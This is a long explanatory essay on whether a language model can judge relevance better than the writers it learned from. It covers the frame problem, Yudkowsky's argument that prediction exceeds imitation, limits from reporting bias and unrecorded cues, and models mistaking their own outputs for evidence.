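# Whether a language model can judge what is relevant better than anyone whose text it learned from

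## What a relevance judgment is and how a language model could make one

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. People wrote most of that text because something in it mattered to them or to a reader. Researchers disagree about whether such a program could judge what matters in a situation better than any of the people it learned from, especially in situations nobody has written about. An ordinary hospital case shows what such a judgment involves.

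A woman arrives for an MRI scan of her knee. Her forty-page file lists her blood pressure, an allergy to penicillin, a broken wrist, the name of her insurer and, in a family doctor's old note about her hobbies, the fact that she welds garden sculptures. An MRI scanner is a very strong magnet. People who weld or grind steel sometimes have a steel splinter in an eye without knowing it, and the magnet can move the splinter and damage the eye. The welding is therefore the only detail in the file that changes what the radiographer should do next. A radiographer who notices it will ask about it and may order an X-ray of the woman's eyes before she goes near the scanner.

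Picking out the hobby is a relevance judgment. Such a judgment selects, from everything known about a situation, the few considerations that should affect what one concludes or does. Which considerations these are depends on the goal. The welding doesn't matter for an ultrasound of the same knee, and for an antibiotic prescription the allergy matters instead. Hospitals now include the question about metal on a checklist, so someone has already made this judgment for the radiographer. It is harder to explain how anyone makes one without a checklist.

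### The frame problem

AI researchers ran into this difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could deduce their effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a program has two rules: painting a thing gives it the new colour, and moving a thing puts it in the new place. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house into the garden, anyone can see that the result is a blue object in the garden. The program can deduce only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a thing changes its colour.

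The obvious repair is to add statements about what each action leaves unchanged (moving does not affect colour, painting does not affect position). Logicians call these frame axioms. A program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require nearly 100,000 statements, almost all of them tedious to write. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy defined the frame problem as the problem of avoiding this work.

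A simpler approach would be to replace the whole list with a rule of thumb that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule has endless exceptions, such as moving the object into a pot of paint, so conclusions drawn from it sometimes have to be withdrawn. Classical logic doesn't allow that, because a new premise can only add conclusions. Researchers built new logics that do allow it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have more or less solved the frame problem in this narrow form.

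The wide form is the separate problem of how a reasoner finds what is relevant without checking everything it knows. Its best-known statement is a story about robots in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

The first robot, R1, only has to look after itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, recognizes that the battery is on a wagon, and infers that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery out. It pulls the wagon out in time, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not inferred that the bomb would come out with the wagon.

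So the designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. Faced with the same room, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers conclude that their robot must learn to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. Their next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

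In Dennett's story, R2D1 has a correct test of relevance but fails because it applies the test to everything, which is the work a sense of relevance should spare it. A designer needs, in Dennett's words, "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and it must do so without first going through it all to choose what to ignore.

A language model is a statistical machine, but knowing how likely everything is doesn't settle which likelihoods to look at. Dennett supposes that the robot R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It assigns 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.5 to the door opening outwards, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot still has to find the probability about the bomb among all the others, and nothing about the figure 0.997 makes it stand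 out.

Dennett also borrows a puzzle from McCarthy in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two. One solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle does not rule one out. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Ordinary people ignore the possibility of a bridge and assume the boat has oars, without going through a list of possible bridges and leaks. The oars are an unstated requirement, a condition that the goal imposes but the description does not mention.

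One response in the 1970s was to give programs stereotypes of familiar situations, which Marvin Minsky called frames and Roger Schank called scripts. A program with a restaurant script would attend to the menu and the bill and assume the rest was normal. Dennett allowed that such programs behave quite well when situations fit their stereotypes. When situations don't fit, the programs fail much as insects do when a fixed routine misfires, and a human designer has to patch them. People have stereotypes too, he thought, but they also have a deeper understanding to fall back on. Nobody at the time had a workable account of how a system could write its own scripts from experience. That much has changed with language models, which acquire enormous numbers of such patterns in training without anyone writing them by hand. Whether they also acquire a deeper understanding to fall back on is close to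 the question this report addresses.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to think that no simple trick could judge relevance. Fodor (1985), *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasts perception with thought. Perception uses only a small store of information of its own. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after one has measured them, because the measurement never reaches the visual system. Thought is not limited in this way. Fodor argued that the higher the mental process, the more it depends on bringing together information from seemingly unrelated fields, and that scientific discovery is the same process on a larger scale.

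If that is right, relevance has no local test, meaning one that examines a single fact by itself. No feature of the sentence "she welds garden sculptures" marks it as medically important. It becomes important only when combined with a fact about magnets, a fact about steel and a plan to scan a knee, and a different plan would have called for other facts. Fast lookup doesn't remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but the mystery is how a reasoner would work out that it needed to look up bananas and mandolins. Writing rules for which facts matter in which context doesn't solve the problem either, because the program must then recognise the context, which requires knowing which features of the context matter. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical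 critic of early AI, called this a regress of contexts.

In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Pinker (2005) fairly objects that Fodor attributes to one person's common sense what the whole scientific community achieved over millennia. Common sense is much more modest, so the gap between human minds and computational models may be an illusion. This objection helps the case for a program that only has to match a person. It helps much less if the program is supposed to do better than everyone it learned from, because the scientific standard is then the right one.

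### What a language model does

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that might come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). A program produces all of the model's text by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and running the model again on the longer sequence.

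The probabilities come from training on trillions of tokens of existing text, the written record. At each point in that text the model assigns its probabilities, and the training procedure compares them with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or prediction loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose a hospital leaflet reads "Tell the radiographer if you have ever worked with metal", and two models have seen everything up to the last word:

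- Model A gives "metal" a probability of 0.60, so its loss is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51.
- Model B gives "metal" a probability of 0.01, so its loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61.

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the average loss. The loss depends only on how well the model predicted what the writer wrote. If a careless writer had written "animals", Model A's loss would have been higher because it expected the better word.

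A model could acquire a sense of relevance from the choices writers make about what to include. Whoever wrote that leaflet could have asked patients about their pets or their taste in music, but asked about metal because patients get hurt otherwise. A model that lowers its loss on millions of such passages must come to give high probability to the considerations that people with something at stake would raise next. The result can be called borrowed relevance, a sense of what matters that a system acquires from the outputs of others who had concerns, without having concerns of its own.

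Dennett's R1D1 had a perfect table of probabilities about wheels, doors and elephants, but nobody had sorted them by relevance. A language model's probabilities are for what a writer would mention next, so they already reflect writers' judgments of relevance. The model also avoids R2D1's delays, because it produces each token by running the context once through a fixed network, without going through its stored facts one by one. (Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can still waste plenty of time.) So a language model escapes the part of the frame problem that concerns speed. It still has to judge relevance correctly, which is hardest where no writer has already done so.

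A setting called temperature affects which judgment a model produces. Suppose a model gives "metal" a probability of 0.6, "animals" 0.3 and "asbestos" 0.1. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens in those proportions, so four times in ten it produces something other than "metal". To apply a temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of "metal" rises to about 78 percent at T = 0.5 and 99.9 percent at T = 0.1. At low temperatures, the model therefore chooses its most probable output almost every time. When most writers would have named the right consideration, the model rarely repeats the scattered mistakes of the others, but it also almost always misses a consideration that most writers would have missed.

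A model with only this training is a base model. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since the text it learned from also includes lists of questions. Developers train the assistants that people use further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human raters or, as Shanahan and colleagues note, from another language model used as a critic. For mathematics and programming, they now often come from a check on the result, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests.

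Training that checks the result can reward a consideration that no writer ever thought of. If an assistant trained this way notices something that every source missed, the scoring may be the reason, so its success is weak evidence about what prediction alone can do.

### Simulators and simulacra

When a language model calls a fact decisive, the judgment may be that of a character the model is simulating. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed distinguishing the predictive model, called a simulator, from the characters and processes whose text it produces, called simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues adopt this distinction and connect it with role play. The prompt sets a scene, and the model continues the text as someone who fits that scene would. If the prompt describes a helpful expert, the model produces its best approximation of what that expert would say.

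Shanahan and colleagues add that role play is a slightly misleading picture because an actor knows the part in advance. They compare a chatbot to a player in the game of twenty questions who hasn't settled on an object. The chatbot's answers are consistent with its earlier ones, but if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the range of characters a model could play narrows as the text goes on. Someone who asks a model twice from the same starting point which fact in a file matters most may get different facts with equally fluent justifications.

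If a hurried, mediocre radiographer would overlook the welding, a model continuing that person's notes can be expected to overlook it too. The oversight belongs to the simulacrum, and a different prompt might produce one that catches it, so one bad answer is weak evidence of the best the simulator could do.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that a simulator can do at least as much as all its possible characters put together. But a model that can simulate a thousand specialists still has to produce one text at a time, and it can combine what two of them would notice only if it can produce a character who notices both. They also hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, so nothing is at stake for it in any of its texts.

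There are two main theoretical positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argues that predicting writers well can require more competence than the writers had. Dreyfus held that things matter only to a being with concerns, so a model without concerns would have to rely on what people find relevant.

### Three senses of exceeding

"Better than anyone it learned from" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others. In this report, a "source" is any agent whose output is in the training data.

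The most modest version of the claim is that the model beats the best single source on average. Suppose a hospital gives the same 1,000 files to a model and to every radiographer whose notes the model learned from. The best radiographer finds the decisive fact in 920 files and the model finds it in 950. The model has a better average than any of them, yet for every file there may be at least one radiographer who would have been right. Everyone sometimes misses things they would usually catch, and a model can score higher just by doing so less often.

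It is harder for a model to be right in a case where every source would be wrong. A patient's file might record that she "dressed castings" at a foundry in the 1970s. None of the radiographers knows that this means grinding the rough metal off them, and a labour historian who does know has never thought about MRI scanners. Each of them would send her straight in for the scan, but a model that connects the phrase with the danger of metal in a scanner would stop her.

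A model could also find a consideration that no source recorded. In the foundry case, the danger of steel in the eye was already in the written record, and only its application to this patient was new. Suppose instead that a model's training text ended before anyone had written that steel in the eye is a hazard in a scanner. If the model raised that hazard when someone asked what could go wrong, it would add to the record. This case is not sharply distinct from the foundry case, because the record would already have contained the facts that magnets pull steel and that welders get steel in their eyes. Almost any discovery looks like a combination of known facts once somebody has made it. But someone first has to see that these facts, out of all the facts there are, belong together, which is Fodor's problem again.

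These definitions don't mention human beings because not all of the written record comes from them. It also contains the games and analyses of chess engines, which have played better than any person for many years, and a great deal of text from other AI models, some of which developers add on purpose. A language model that learned chess from engine games could beat every grandmaster without exceeding its sources in any of the three senses. So even if a predictor's sources limit how well it can judge relevance, that limit need not be the human level.

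Whether a consideration counts as a discovery can also change from one model to the next. Suppose that one model, after reinforcement learning, produces a consideration that no one had recorded, and its answer ends up on a public web page. If the next model trains on that page and produces the same sentence, it may only be imitating the first. Nobody could tell the discovery from the imitation without knowing what each model had trained on.

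## The argument that predicting writers takes more than their own competence

Yudkowsky's main point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short essay about OpenAI's GPT language models, is that predicting the exact words someone will write can be much harder than writing them. If so, training keeps rewarding a model for improving after it has reached the level of the people whose writing it learns from. Yudkowsky was arguing against the common assumption that a program that learns by predicting human writing can at best become as good as the people who wrote it. The reasoning behind that assumption is that all the program's lessons come from those people, and the prediction loss penalises it for expecting anything they didn't write.

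This argument bears on relevance only if the extra ability needed is telling what matters. Some of Yudkowsky's examples do require that, but others require an ability to understand the writer.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

One example is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list chose two primes and multiplied them. A model reads the line from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage this with large primes. The example shows only that a predictor may need an ability that the writer never used.

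A teacher writing up a medical case already knows that lead from a glazed jug poisoned the patient, and can mention the jug among a dozen dull details on page one and give the diagnosis on page two. A model predicting page two has to pick out the jug without that hindsight. The teacher might well have missed it when the patient first walked in, and if so, the model has to be better than the teacher was at judging what is relevant.

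Yudkowsky also points to the results sections of scientific papers. Researchers run an experiment because they can't predict the result, and then they write down what happened. A model trained on their paper lowers its loss by predicting a result that the researchers couldn't.

The AGI Friday newsletter article *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) applies this to medicine with an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who see a new disease they don't understand write down that a patient farms bats and has a cough, and later that the patient has a fever. Predicting the fever takes insight that the doctors didn't need when they wrote it down.

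Training would reward that insight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the notes cover 1,000 patients with a cough. Fifty of them farm bats, and 45 of those later run a fever, as do 95 of the other 950. A model that ignores occupations gives everyone a 14 percent chance of fever, and its average loss on the word that records whether the patient had one is 0.405. A model that has learned the connection gives bat farmers 90 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and its average loss is 0.325. Training therefore favours the second model, even though no doctor ever wrote that the bats were connected to the fevers.

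This is the best case for the third sense of exceeding, in which a model finds a consideration that no source recorded. The details were in the record, but nobody had written that they mattered. The model can find such a consideration only if the doctors wrote down what their patients did for a living, because it can't learn from context that writers leave out.

Cleo Nardo argues in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* that although people typed the text on the internet, its causes include everything those people dealt with. Nardo suggests thinking of the whole universe as the writer, with humans as "the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". In Nardo's example, if the training text contains many games played by the chess engine Stockfish, a model can lower its loss by learning to play at Stockfish's level, no matter who typed out the moves. Nardo does not claim that a language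 model will reach that level.

However, Stockfish counts as a source, so a model that matched it would outperform people without outperforming its sources. The disease, by contrast, isn't an agent and never judged anything, so a model that learned from the disease's effects that bats matter would have learned something about relevance that no agent had to know first.

### What it takes to predict an oversight

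Unlike the record of a fever, most sentences about what matters express a judgment that may be wrong, such as a radiographer's note that there is "no reason to delay the scan". Yudkowsky argues that predicting errors also takes more than making them. He imagines a mind that knows someone well enough to predict which mistakes that person will make. If this mind became an actress and played the person, she would make the same mistakes on stage, but that would not show that she is just as error-prone.

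In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that could hear the first three words and give "mongo" a probability of 20 percent would have to know the speaker extremely well. Yudkowsky says that GPTs were not at this level.

But knowing a speaker very well is different from knowing the subject they are judging. To predict whether a radiographer will notice that a patient welds, it would help a model to know how long the radiographer has been on shift, whether the form has a box for hobbies, and whether the hospital had an accident last year. None of these facts affects whether welding makes the scan dangerous.

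Computational mechanics, a field that James Crutchfield and colleagues developed, makes the distinction exact. It measures how much memory a system needs to produce a sequence and how much an observer needs to predict it. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, introduce the difference with a mouse running from a fox. The mouse has the smaller brain, but it survives if generating its path takes fewer resources than the fox needs to predict it.

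A very small source can do this. It has two hidden states, A and B, and emits a 1 or a 0 at each step:

- In state A it always emits 1. It then stays in A or moves to B, with equal chance.
- In state B it either emits 1 and stays in B, or emits 0 and returns to A, with equal chance.

An observer sees only the symbols. A 0 shows that the source has just returned to A. Each 1 after that leaves the observer less certain of the state, because the source may have moved to B undetected.

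Suppose the observer has seen n ones since the last 0. The source could have stayed in A throughout, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ because n coin flips all had to go the same way. Or it could have moved to B at any one of the n steps and stayed there, and each of those n histories also has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The odds in favour of B are therefore n to 1, so the observer should assign B a probability of n/(n+1). Only B can emit a 0, and it does so half the time, so the probability that the next symbol is a 0 is n/(2(n+1)).

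| Ones since the last 0 | Probability that the source is in B | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9/20 |

The prediction is different for every n, so a perfect predictor of this source has to distinguish infinitely many situations, as Travers and Crutchfield show in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011). The source itself has only two states and spends half its time in each, so it carries one bit of memory. A perfect predictor carries about 2.71 bits on average, according to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014).

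So Yudkowsky is right that a predictor can need more than the thing it predicts. But here the predictor uses everything extra to work out which state the source is in. The source isn't about anything, so there is no subject the predictor could judge better. Similarly, a model could need more computation than a radiographer to work out that the radiographer stopped reading at page ten, without learning anything about magnets.

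Real networks learn to track hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from sources like the one above. They calculated what an ideal observer should believe about the source's state after each sequence, and looked for those beliefs in the network's internal activity. For a source with three states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a linear fit recovered the same fractal from that activity.

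With another source, different beliefs often led to the same prediction for the next symbol and differed only in what they implied for later ones. The trained network represented these beliefs separately, although predicting only the next symbol did not require it. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

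These sources had at most five states and three symbols, and Shai and colleagues did not show how the networks computed the beliefs. They suggest that a model reading a user's text would likewise have to work out which user is writing and what state that user is in. What a model learns from this depends on what produces the text. It learns some medicine by inferring the hidden course of a disease, but inferring a radiographer's fatigue mostly teaches it about radiographers.

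### Whether training delivers the ability

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that the prediction task has no ceiling at the human level but thought much of the reasoning was faulty. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit objected that one can infer very little from a task's difficulty about what a learner will do with it. If someone offers a passer-by a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famously hard problem in computer science, the passer-by has a very hard task and a strong incentive but doesn't become any cleverer.

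Another commenter proposed a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before choosing their own. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing of interest, because random play does equally well.

Kulveit also pointed out that real predictors have limited resources and must use them sparingly. Some human errors are random and, like lottery numbers, can't be predicted. Others are systematic, and the simplest way to predict these is often to copy the process that produces them. I know of no better objection to the actress analogy, because a predictor that copies this process need not be a superior mind playing a part.

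A network can predict a writer who reads only the first ten pages of a file by giving little weight to page thirty. It doesn't have to detect the welding there and then suppress it.

For the two-state source, a predictor that counts up to 49 ones and then stops counting is never wrong about the chance of a 0 by more than one percentage point. It needs only fifty states, which fit into six bits, whereas perfect prediction needs infinitely many. Feng and Meng (2026) proved a related result in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* for a different class of sources, in which any hidden state can follow any other. For these sources, the memory needed to answer questions about the future with an error of at most ε grows only like log(1/ε), however far ahead the questions reach. Near-perfect prediction can therefore take much less memory than perfect prediction, and a model under pressure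 to save memory may never acquire the abilities that only perfect prediction requires.

A model with limited capacity can neglect rare judgments of relevance with little effect on its average loss. Raising the probability of the right word from 0.01 to 0.60 lowers the loss on that word by about 4.1. If such a judgment is needed once in ten million tokens, the average loss falls by about 0.0000004. If commas make up 5 percent of tokens, lowering the loss on each comma by 0.001 would lower the average loss more than a hundred times as much. A large enough network can learn both, but training does little to make it learn the rare judgment early or well.

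Yudkowsky answered that Kulveit had read his claim as stronger than it was. He was replying to people who think that a model learning to imitate humans has no use for abilities that humans lack, and he meant only that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. His answer seems right. It removes one reason to expect a model's abilities to stop at the human level, but it doesn't show that any particular ability beyond that level will appear.

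Models surpassed people at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on, long ago, without becoming better judges of what is relevant. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2024) reports two experiments on ordinary web text, one measuring how often the top guess was correct and the other measuring the probabilities assigned. People did worse than relatively small models in both, although models of that size write far worse than people do. In a 2024 exchange, *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu and habryka discussed whether a model would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output resembled human text. Habryka expected many vastly superhuman capabilities, but the examples were remembering more facts, predicting tokens better and writing code faster, none of which is a better sense of what matters.

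In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that calling a model "just" a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with the way it works. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about sex. Many neuroscientists also think that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensations. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it compares quantities by rotating helical curves in a six-dimensional space, a method that the training task didn't specify.

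This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that prediction rules out real judgment. The comparison with the brain is weaker for relevance, because the brain and the model are corrected differently. Someone who overlooks a tiger gets a painful surprise, while a model that overlooks the welding is penalized only if the text later mentions the welding or an injured eye. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also objected that prediction leaves out a speaker's motives for producing the next word and the speaker's evaluation of it.

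### The gap between knowing and showing

A model that had learned to judge relevance better than the writers it learned from might still reproduce their poor judgments when it predicts their text. If 95 percent of radiographers would not mention the welding, a perfect predictor continuing their notes will leave it out 95 percent of the time, because mentioning it more often would increase the prediction loss.

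The same model could reveal its knowledge in another document. Given the woman's file and the opening of an incident report written after her scan, it might use the welding to predict the injury, giving a high probability to "pain in the left eye". But given the same file and the opening of the radiographer's notes from an hour earlier, it would write that there was no reason to delay. The same problem arises with the bat farmers. A model may use the bats to predict a fever, but when someone asks which detail in the file matters most, it predicts a doctor's answer, which would have been the cough.

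Someone with access to the model's probabilities could get around this by changing one detail at a time and watching the prediction, instead of asking for a judgment. If replacing "farms bats" with "farms sheep" cuts the probability of a fever from 90 to 10 percent, and replacing "left-handed" with "right-handed" changes nothing, the model is treating the bats as relevant. Like the method of Dennett's robot R2D1, this is laborious, because it means going through every detail in the file, although a computer can test 400 details quickly. Someone must also have chosen fever as the outcome to watch, and a detail that predicts an outcome need not cause it.

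### Whether a prompt can call up a better judge

An easier way would be to ask for a better character. Users often begin a prompt with a description such as "You are a radiographer with thirty years of experience". In a base model, this shifts the predictions towards text that follows such descriptions in the training text. If experienced radiographers usually notice that the welding matters and trainees usually don't, the prompt should help. But the model is still predicting what a radiographer would write, so if all radiographers would miss a danger, the character would too. The description is also unreliable, because many people who call themselves experts write nonsense.

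A prompt can describe the result instead of the writer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If a model has learned from chess games whose headings name the winner, a user can write "White wins" at the top and ask for White's moves. The commenter thought a good enough predictor would then play better than the humans in its training data. Another commenter replied that the model would still be matching patterns in human games, and that Stockfish does not have that limitation.

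Suppose the prompt states that a later review praised the notes for finding the one detail that mattered. The probability of each possible detail is then, by Bayes' rule, proportional to how likely a writer was to name it multiplied by how likely the review was to praise notes that named it.

Take the patient who once "dressed castings" at a foundry. Say the model expects 90 percent of writers to name her penicillin allergy as the detail that matters, 9.9 percent a broken wrist and 0.1 percent the foundry. Say it also expects reviewers to praise the right answer 90 percent of the time. The result depends on how often they praise a wrong one:

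| Detail named in the notes | Without the prompt | With it, if reviewers praise 1 wrong answer in 100 | With it, if reviewers praise 1 wrong answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | 90% | 83% | 9% |
| Broken wrist | 9.9% | 9% | 1% |
| Foundry work | 0.1% | 8% | 90% |

With careless reviewers, the foundry becomes about eighty times as likely but remains less likely than the allergy. With strict reviewers, it becomes much more likely than the allergy. The prompt therefore works only if praise in the written record reliably goes to good judgments and the model can identify which answer deserves it. If the model assigns zero probability to a writer naming the foundry, no amount of praise will raise it.

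The hardest case is a prompt for text that nobody has been able to write. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested that a model might produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven, if the prompt announced a proof that experts had thoroughly verified, even if no human in the training data could have found one. On this view, the model would infer from the prompt that the author was more capable than any in its training data. But it could also infer that the author was a crank, since many failed proofs begin with the same announcement. Now that the written record contains so much AI text, it might infer that the most likely author is another AI model and reproduce that model's oversights.

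Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more hopeful in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He proposed asking a sufficiently capable network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He thought there was a good chance that the network could extrapolate to the answer even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the network would get the insight, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, because predicting them well requires understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind their behaviour. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

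The record contains the notes of trainees, competent radiographers and excellent ones, so a model could learn how notes change with skill. Trainees may check the referral form, while better radiographers ask about jobs and the best ask about hobbies too. Extending that trend might lead the model to ask about jobs the patient left fifty years ago, and so to find out about the foundry. But training never tests this extension, because there are no notes by the imaginary better radiographer to compare it with. The model could just as easily extend a superficial trend and produce someone who asks more questions in a more confident tone.

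Sutskever later suggested to Patel, in November 2025, that poor generalisation, combined with training aimed at the tests, might explain why models did so much better on evaluations than in real use. Extrapolating to a person wiser than any in the data would be an especially hard kind of generalisation.

Developers no longer have to rely on prompts to get a model to show what it knows. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, points out that reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts as well as from existing text. A model that mentions the foundry in one attempt out of a thousand could learn to mention it every time, even if no writer would have. But this requires a scoring method that gives the better answer a higher score. An X-ray can settle whether there is steel in the patient's eye, but many judgments of relevance have no such check,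 and their scores come from people or models that may have missed the same thing.

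## The argument that borrowed relevance ends where the written record ends

Yudkowsky's argument works only where the text contains enough clues for a good predictor to use. One objection is that writers respond to things they never write down, so part of what guided their judgments is missing from the record. Another is that even a model that had every fact might be unable to tell which ones matter in a new situation, because nothing matters to it. These objections are distinct, because a camera might make up for missing facts but would not give the model concerns.

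### What writers leave out

People rarely state what every reader already knows, a habit that researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), a study of what language models learn about colour, connects it with a maxim of the philosopher Paul Grice, roughly that a speaker should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Hardly anyone writes that a banana is yellow, but someone may well write that a banana is green, because then it isn't ready to eat. A model that only counted the colours next to the word "banana" would therefore overestimate how common green bananas are.

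The same habit distorts a record of what matters. Rare dangers get a great deal of attention, while the ordinary conditions that every plan depends on get almost none, such as the oars in the rowing boat. Unstated requirements are exactly what a considerate writer leaves out. (A later section describes tests built on such gaps, including one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.)

How much harm this does depends on the model. Earlier studies found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate the bias in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone. This makes sense if a few texts, such as children's books, state the obvious.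 Today's models are far larger still, so facts that most writers omit but a few mention are probably not a serious obstacle, though facts that nobody writes down may still be.

People who depend on other people's words have the same difficulty. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals fit the poor information about colour in sighted people's speech. Reporting bias is therefore a problem with learning from language, for people as well as models.

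### A cue that nobody records

Suppose the doctors at a clinic order a blood test exactly when a patient looks pale, as 30 percent of their patients do. They never mention the paleness in their notes, and the only related thing they record is whether they ordered the test.

The best prediction a model can learn from these notes is a 30 percent chance of a test for every patient. The model's average loss is then 0.611, while an observer who could see the patients would have a loss of zero. Neither more notes of the same kind nor a bigger network would close that gap, because the model already predicts as well as the notes allow.

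At a low temperature the model always writes "no test", so it agrees with the doctors 70 percent of the time but misses every pale patient. At temperature 1 it orders tests at random for 30 percent of patients, catches only 30 percent of the pale ones, and agrees with the doctors 58 percent of the time. Any of these doctors could make the judgment at a glance, but the model can't, even though it was trained on every decision they ever made.

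*Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) gives the general condition that fails here. Text is a reliable guide to a particular situation only if it is sufficient, meaning that knowing the writer's circumstances as well as the text so far would not help predict what comes next. In symbols, Xₜ₊₁ ⊥ Zₜ | X₁ … Xₜ, where the Xs are tokens, Z is everything outside the text that the writer is responding to, and ⊥ means "is independent of". At the clinic, Z is the patient's colour, which completely determines the next words.

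Corielli also shows that a perfect predictor of text can be badly overconfident. In one example, a source has two modes: it either strictly alternates between 0 and 1 or tosses a fair coin for each symbol. If the coin happens to produce 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, a predictor that now gives the alternating mode a 90 percent probability will give the next 0 a probability of 95 percent, although its real chance is 50 percent. The 95 percent figure is correct given the symbols so far. Raising the temperature would lower it, but would also cause mistakes whenever the source really was alternating, and no temperature setting can identify which mode the source is in.

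A written description of a new situation can look just like that of an old one. If the unusual thing about a patient isn't in the notes, a model will give a routine answer with confidence that would be justified in a routine case.

### When a model takes its own words as evidence

The clinic's model makes worse errors when it continues from its own text. Suppose that 80 percent of pale patients have anaemia, as do 5 percent of the others. If a doctor wrote "test ordered", the patient must have been pale, so the model should put the chance of anaemia at 80 percent. But if the model wrote "test ordered" itself, after a random draw, those words give no information about the patient, whose chance of anaemia is still 27.5 percent (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05). If the model treats its own words like a doctor's, it will infer that she is pale and put the chance at 80 percent. If the draw had gone the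 other way, it would have given the same woman a 5 percent chance.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such mistakes self-delusions. Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, which was always the prize. The records don't include what the expert knew beforehand. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize.

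The remedy is for the model to treat its own outputs as interventions, in the sense used in causal inference. In the clinic example, P(pale | "test ordered") is 1, because doctors write those words only about pale patients. But P(pale | do("test ordered")) is 0.3, because the model doesn't affect whether a patient is pale by writing the words itself.

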